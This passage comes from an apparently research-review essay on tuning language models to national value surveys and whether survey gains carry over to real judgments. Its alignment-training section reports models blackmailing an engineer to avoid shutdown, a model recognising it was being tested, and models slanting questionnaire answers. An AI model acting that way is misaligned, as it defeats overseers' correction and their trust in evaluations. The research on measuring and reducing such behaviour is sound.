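The following procedure combines these safeguards. The numbers are suggestions that assume question-to-question variation like that in the earlier example.

1. **State the claim.** Before training, the team writes down whether it wants to improve forecasts for named groups or the model's default answers. It also fixes the score, the countries, the human sampling floor and the smallest gain that would matter.
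2. **Split by family.** It groups questions that share a wording, a topic or strongly correlated human answers. It then holds out whole families, including at least one complete topic.
3. **Separate choosing from testing.** It uses one set of held-out families to choose prompts and checkpoints, and counts how often it looks at the scores. It opens a second set, from another organization's survey, once, after it has fixed every setting.
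4. **Compare with simple rivals.** These are equal shares for every option, a statistical prediction from related training questions, the untuned model, and a model that had the same training with another country's answers. A gain that the last of these also achieves isn't knowledge of the country.
5. **Add audit items.** The team writes new versions of 40 ordinary questions and asks about 1,000 people in the country to answer them, with half of the sample getting each version. With 40 pairs, it could detect a difference of about 0.02 between the gain on ordinary items and the gain on audit items.
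6. **Report the uncertainty.** It gives distances before and after tuning, with margins of error that treat each family of questions as a unit. It also reports the results for every country and the total number of models and prompts it tried.
7. **Forecast an unreleased survey.** It publishes its predictions before any results are out, and later compares them with copying the last wave. For new questions, it uses the statistical prediction from step 4 as the rival.
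8. **Match the test to the claim.** If the claim is about default answers, the team repeats steps 3 to 6 with prompts that name no country or group. If it also says that the model acts on a population's values, it needs a separate test of conduct, however well the model does on the held-out questions.

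## Whether survey gains show up outside questionnaires

Training on survey-style answers can change how a model judges concrete situations. The best evidence is the experiment by Nie and colleagues described earlier, in which three small models shifted their verdicts on Reddit disputes by an average of 5.1 to 18.5 percent. However, the training's failure on one of the values is more informative about a possible Goodhart effect than these averages are.

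### From ratings to verdicts

Nie and colleagues started with 594 statements, each expressing one of Schwartz's ten basic values, and combined them with reworded instructions to make 16,000 training examples. For each value, they trained an adapter to rate statements about that value 1 out of 6 and to repeat the model's original ratings for all other statements.

In one of the test disputes, the writer refuses to lend a large sum to a friend in financial trouble. Someone who cares a lot about security would probably approve, while someone who cares little about it might not. GPT-4o labeled each dispute with the value at stake and the verdict expected from someone who gives that value little weight. Two people rated the reasonableness of 290 of these labels on a five-point scale, giving the choice of value an average of 4.1 and the expected verdict 4.4.

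The verdict shift compares each adapter with the control adapter, which had learned the original ratings:

shift = change in expected verdict − change in opposite verdict + 0.5 · change in remaining verdict,

where each change is a change in the verdict's probability. Moving 10 points of probability from one verdict to its opposite therefore counts as 20 percent, and Qwen's average of 18.5 percent is equivalent to moving about nine points.

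The table covers the seven values with enough disputes. Each cell shows the drop in ratings on new statements, in points, followed by the verdict shift, in percent.

| Value | Falcon3 7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1.8 / 12.5 | 2.4 / 25.6 | 3.0 / 8.7 |
| Achievement | 3.0 / 13.7 | 3.3 / 19.2 | 2.6 / 39.6 |
| Power | 1.5 / −0.9 | 1.6 / 7.4 | 1.9 / 5.4 |
| Security | 2.8 / 10.6 | 3.1 / 12.4 | 3.0 / 60.7 |
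| Conformity | 2.3 / −3.6 | 1.9 / −2.4 | 3.1 / −3.0 |
| Benevolence | 2.6 / 3.5 | 3.6 / 9.0 | 3.5 / 14.0 |
| Universalism | 3.2 / 3.6 | 2.7 / 8.2 | 3.3 / 14.6 |

For five values, verdicts shifted in the expected direction in all three models, by more than chance would explain. A habit of giving low numbers couldn't have caused these shifts, because the disputes contain no rating scale.

But the drop in ratings also predicted the shift in verdicts poorly within each model. Across the seven values, the correlation between the two is about 0.3 for Falcon, 0.4 for Llama and zero for Qwen. Seven values are too few for a precise estimate, and verdicts may be easier to sway on some values than on others. Qwen's high average also depends heavily on Security. Without it, the average would be 9.5 percent, slightly below Llama's 10.2.

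Conformity was the failure, because its ratings fell by 1.9 to 3.1 points but the verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction. Falcon's result became slightly positive when the team gave no credit for the remaining verdict, so "no reliable movement" is a fairer description than "reversal". In Qwen, Conformity ratings fell a little more than Security ratings, yet Security produced the largest verdict shift in the study. A developer who looked only at held-out ratings would have considered both adapters equally successful.

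This is what a causal Goodhart effect would look like, but Nie and colleagues didn't test whether Conformity ratings predict verdicts in untuned models, so the ratings may have been a bad proxy from the start. For most of the other values, the verdicts moved as well as the ratings, which is evidence against the strongest form of this effect.

### The wording of the training statements

Nie and colleagues traced the failure to how they had phrased the statements. About 75 percent of the Conformity statements contained words of restraint, such as "follow" or "obey", and only 20 percent contained words of action, such as "choose" or "support". They had GPT-4o rewrite the statements as active goals and trained new adapters. The verdict shifts rose from −3.6, −2.4 and −3.0 percent to 3.6, 2.8 and 2.0 percent. Rewriting statements about self-direction, benevolence and universalism in the opposite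 way weakened the shifts in every model. For universalism in Qwen, the shift fell from 14.6 percent to −11.8 percent.

Rewriting the Conformity statements as active goals may also have slightly changed the value they express. The result still matters for tuning on real surveys, because many World Values Survey items, such as how important God is or how justifiable abortion is, don't mention an action that the respondent might take. If Nie and colleagues are right about the cause, such items may transfer poorly, and a developer can't simply reword them, because the published human answers were given to the original wording.

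The team also tested the models on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures where the player chooses actions to reach goals and earn points. All three models scored 3.1 to 9.6 points lower after being trained to care less about achievement. When they were trained to care less about power, Llama's score on the games' measure of power rose by 5.5, Qwen's didn't change and Falcon's fell by 1.7. The training statements about power mostly describe legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, which isn't quite what the games measure.

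Raising a value worked less well than lowering it, probably in part because the models already rated most values highly. The average shifts from raising were 0.6, 3.6 and 2.1 percent in the intended direction. Matching a real population would usually require raising some values and lowering others.

### How well questionnaires predict people's own judgments

A gap between a tuned model's survey answers and its conduct is easier to interpret if we know how large the gap is in people. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, collected both kinds of evidence from the same individuals. Their dataset, Re3Culture, covers more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in two value questionnaires, one of which had 21 items based on Schwartz's theory. They then picked realistic situations they considered important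 in their culture, ranked the values that mattered in each one and wrote a response. The dataset contains answers to more than 6,000 such questions.

Yao and colleagues took pairs of values that a participant had ranked differently in a situation and checked whether the questionnaire put them in the same order. It did so about 53 percent of the time, when guessing would achieve 50. If both sets of priorities followed normal distributions with a correlation of r, the expected accuracy would be

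1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

so 53 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. The questionnaires did contain some information about the individual, since the answers of people with very different profiles predicted a participant's priorities less well.

The link is weak partly because priorities depend on the topic. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law and social justice (0.20 against 0.15) but less on personal life choices (0.12 against 0.36), so no single questionnaire profile can match both rankings.

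The 53 percent figure probably makes the questionnaires look worse than they are. The short Schwartz questionnaire has only two or three items per value. A language model translated participants' own choices of values into Schwartz's categories, and the comparison included only values participants had already picked as relevant. Participants also only made judgments about the situations, so the study doesn't show what people would do in them.

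Survey match scores also usually compare populations rather than individuals. Averaging over many people removes a lot of noise, so a country's survey results may predict its typical behavior fairly well even if one person's answers predict little. The links to fertility rates and democratic institutions mentioned earlier are at the population level. For individuals, at least, survey answers are a loose proxy for behavior even before anyone tunes a model to match them. If a tuned model matches a country's survey but judges a family quarrel differently from people there, tuning may not have caused the difference, because people who give the same survey answers also disagree about family quarrels.

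Matching final answers can also be misleading. A Singaporean and a Chinese participant both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the Singaporean was concerned about accuracy and the Chinese participant about public order. A model trained only on their shared answer could have learned either priority, and the two would lead to different advice about, say, an accurate report that might cause a panic.

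### Stated values and chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) makes a similar comparison for untuned models. Seven models rated their agreement with 56 values in 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria or work in India. In a separate task, they chose between two actions, one that expressed the value and one that rejected it. The rating and the choice conflicted in 14 percent of cases for GPT-4o and 19 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo, with the other models in between.

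Shen and colleagues call the gap substantial, mainly because of low F1 scores, which ranged from 0.18 to 0.56 in their summary. They calculated F1 for the "disagree" answers, which make up only 20 to 30 percent of the total, and they acknowledge that this lowers the scores. The conflict rate is easier to interpret. If a model agreed 75 percent of the time in both tasks and the answers were unrelated, they would conflict in

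2 · 0.75 · 0.25 = 37.5 percent

of cases. The models did much better than that, so their stated values do predict their choices. However, many of the actions spell out the value so clearly that choosing one is not very different from answering the first question again.

Questionnaire answers are more weakly linked to choices in dilemmas where several values compete. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) built such dilemmas from 3,000 Reddit posts, each with four possible actions representing different values. The correlation between questionnaire answers and choices was 0.32 for ten models and 0.41 for 47 Americans. These correlations are calculated across only ten values, so the small difference is not good evidence that models are less consistent than people.

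They also found that the choices of any two models correlated at 0.99 or higher, whereas correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. This makes a Goodhart effect hard to detect, because if untuned models all behave alike, survey scores have no differences in conduct to predict. Showing that scores predicted conduct before tuning would require a test on which the models differ.

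In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) came closer to everyday use by calculating how likely each of eight open models was to write each of five possible replies to 104 real requests for help or advice. Earlier research had linked the replies to particular values using ratings from 681 people. Two versions of a value questionnaire gave similar rankings of a model's values, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between questionnaire results and reply probabilities was only about 0.3. The human raters' questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with, so the replies can reveal values.

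They also compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Tuning raised questionnaire scores for socially approved values in 11 of 12 comparisons, but in the reply probabilities the same values rose in seven cases and fell in five. Across the ten values, the changes in questionnaire scores were essentially unrelated to the changes in reply probabilities. Instruction tuning doesn't aim at a survey score, so this isn't a Goodhart effect from survey tuning, but it shows that training can move questionnaire answers and ordinary replies in different directions.

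Prompts had a similar effect. When Song and colleagues told models to answer as, for example, an older person or a conservative, the models' questionnaire answers generally shifted in the same directions as real groups' answers differ in the European Social Survey. The models' probabilities of producing prewritten replies also shifted, but not in the directions found among people. Freely written replies might give different results.

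### Dilemmas and free answers

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) turned the ten topics of the Inglehart–Welzel map into 600 dilemmas. Instead of asking how important religion is, for instance, one dilemma asks whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. The researchers used the probabilities the model assigned to the two options to determine its answer.

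Direct questions had worked badly with the same small models. Llama refused 10 percent of them when the prompt only named a country and 30 percent when it described the country in detail. Forty percent of Qwen's answers were 5 or 6 out of 10. The dilemmas avoided both problems and shifted all three models toward secular and self-expression values. A model's place on the map therefore depends on the form of the question as well as its topic.

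That makes comparison with people harder, because countries' positions on the map come from direct answers. Dang and colleagues gave 65 Vietnamese people both the direct questions and matching dilemmas. On six of the ten topics, people's direct answers were significantly related to their choices in the dilemmas, according to at least one statistical test. The sample may have been too small to detect a relationship on the other four. Still, the distance between a model and Vietnam may partly reflect the difference between dilemmas and direct questions.

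Another approach is to drop the answer options. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, asked five models to answer as a 52-year-old married man in Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. They used four formats: the original options, the same options in reverse order, a request for a clear stance, and an invitation to speak freely. GPT-4o converted the free answers to the survey's scale.

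One study concludes that models match people better when the models can answer freely. Llama 3.3's score for Germany, with prompts in German, rose from 51 percent with the original options to 87 percent with free answers. But GPT-4o's score for Bangladesh, with prompts in English, fell from 85 to 62 percent. With prompts in local languages, the original format scored best in two of the 15 combinations of model and country. If all four formats were equally good, it would score best in about four by chance, so the general advantage of free answers is uncertain. Each score also rests on only ten questions.

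Open-ended questions avoid the response biases that come with numbered options, so they are useful as audit items. But a model's opinion on whether abortion is justifiable is still a survey answer, even in free text, and may not predict what the model would tell a pregnant user who asks for advice.

### Models that recognize a questionnaire

People give more flattering answers when they know they are being assessed. Models do something similar, and they can often identify what a questionnaire measures. Song and colleagues asked models whether a given item measured a given value or trait. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.69 and 0.83 for established questionnaires and 0.09 for the everyday requests and replies. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that 21 models could recall items from four well-known questionnaires, score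 them and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

Recognizing what an item measures seems to influence a model's answers. On a personality questionnaire, the trait an item was meant to measure explained 49 percent of the variation in a typical model's answers. After Song and colleagues replaced obvious words such as "talkative" with descriptions of behavior, that figure fell to 24 percent. On a values questionnaire, it fell from 53 to 43 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Rewording also brought the questionnaire results somewhat closer to the reply probabilities.

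In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) measured how much models can skew their answers. Nine models played 50 invented people and filled in a personality questionnaire twice, once told to be honest and once told to make the best possible impression. The answers changed a great deal on ordinary rating scales. They changed much less when the models had to choose between two equally flattering statements, and those answers still largely matched the invented personalities.

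The models in this experiment were told to impress, so it doesn't show how they behave by default. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) cites studies of default behavior in which models exaggerated favorable personality traits and expressed less respectable values, such as hedonism, only when researchers asked about them indirectly. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) found a similar bias in simulated opinion polls when it compared models with respondents to a 2020 American election survey. On most items, GPT-4.1-mini's answers were concentrated on the more socially acceptable option, while people's answers were more spread out.

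Real respondents give less virtuous answers than a model does by default, so tuning the model on their answers would reduce its tilt toward virtue and improve its match with the survey. If the tilt only appears when the text looks like a questionnaire, the improvement might also be limited to questionnaires.

### Evidence from alignment training

Alignment training, which aims to make models behave well, provides a clearer case of a test losing its value. Anthropic had found that models from many companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training this behavior out of older Claude models.

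Training on good responses to stories similar to the test reduced the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 percent. When the same responses included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3 percent. In another dataset, a user faces a moral dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens of this advice improved the test result as much as 85 million tokens of stories similar to the test. But training on the stories didn't improve the models' behavior in separate audits, while the effects of training on advice generalized more broadly. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* points out that training on stories similar to the test therefore makes the test less useful as a signal.

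This is strong evidence of a Goodhart effect, but on a blackmail test rather than a survey. It also shows that the effect depends on how training raises the score, since other training improved both the test result and the audits.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared two ways of training small Qwen models on three simple behaviors: putting answers in a box, showing concern for animals and resisting shutdown. Training on the reason for a behavior generalized better than training on examples alone. Survey tuning usually resembles the less successful method, because its training examples have the same form as the test and give no reasons. Tuning on plain survey answers made some of Adilazuarda and colleagues' models worse at moderation. PLURAL is closer to the more successful method because it turned survey answers into advice. Its human judges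 in India and Japan preferred the tuned models' answers.

However, reasons and good examples don't always carry over. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports on a model trained on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI before its final training. The documents about bad behavior made the model behave worse in situations similar to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, the choice of documents made little difference.

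Training a model on one value can also shift its other values. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured the effect on 66 values in about 11,000 dilemmas. The similarity between two values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with how much training on one affected the other, so a developer can't reliably predict from reading a questionnaire which of the model's other values will shift. The correlation rose to 0.45 when the researchers instead compared the models' internal activations as they applied the values.

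### When scenarios become the target

Survey scores may be only a loose proxy for conduct, but judging models by dilemmas and requests for advice has a similar weakness, because developers could optimize for those too. For example, the blackmail stories were a scenario test, and they became weaker evidence once models were trained on similar stories.

Dang and colleagues have already used cultural dilemmas as a target. They shifted models' activations in a fixed direction and chose the strength of the shift that brought the models' choices closest to a country's position on the cultural map. Combined with a detailed country prompt, the shift brought all three models closer to the four target countries on new dilemmas. In the worst case, Gemma's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 61 to 53 percent. The new dilemmas came from the same generator as the old ones, and the researchers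 didn't test advice or other ordinary tasks, so the improvement may be as narrow as a gain on held-out survey items.

Scenario tests can also be unreliable if the model recognizes them as tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0 percent of Anthropic's scenario tests, but according to the FAR.AI talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, it had recognized that it was being tested.

Scenario tests have some advantages over surveys. There is no published table of each country's answers to memorize, and researchers can keep writing new situations, although they also have to ask people in each country what they would do. In Song and colleagues' study, models could barely identify which values the everyday requests measured. Training for a test also does less harm the closer the test is to the model's actual use. If the test consisted of real questions from users in Nairobi, and Kenyans judged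 the answers, learning to do well on it would mostly mean learning to help Kenyans.

If a team trained on scenarios, the judging would be the weak point. Few teams can pay people to judge every answer, so most would use another language model. GPT-4o was the judge for Nie and colleagues' disputes, and GPT-5 Mini was the judge for PLURAL. Training against such a judge is much like training against a reward model, where Gao and colleagues saw real quality rise at first and then fall. The team would therefore need to test on a different kind of scenario kept out of training, preferably written after training ends, and have people judge at least some of the answers.
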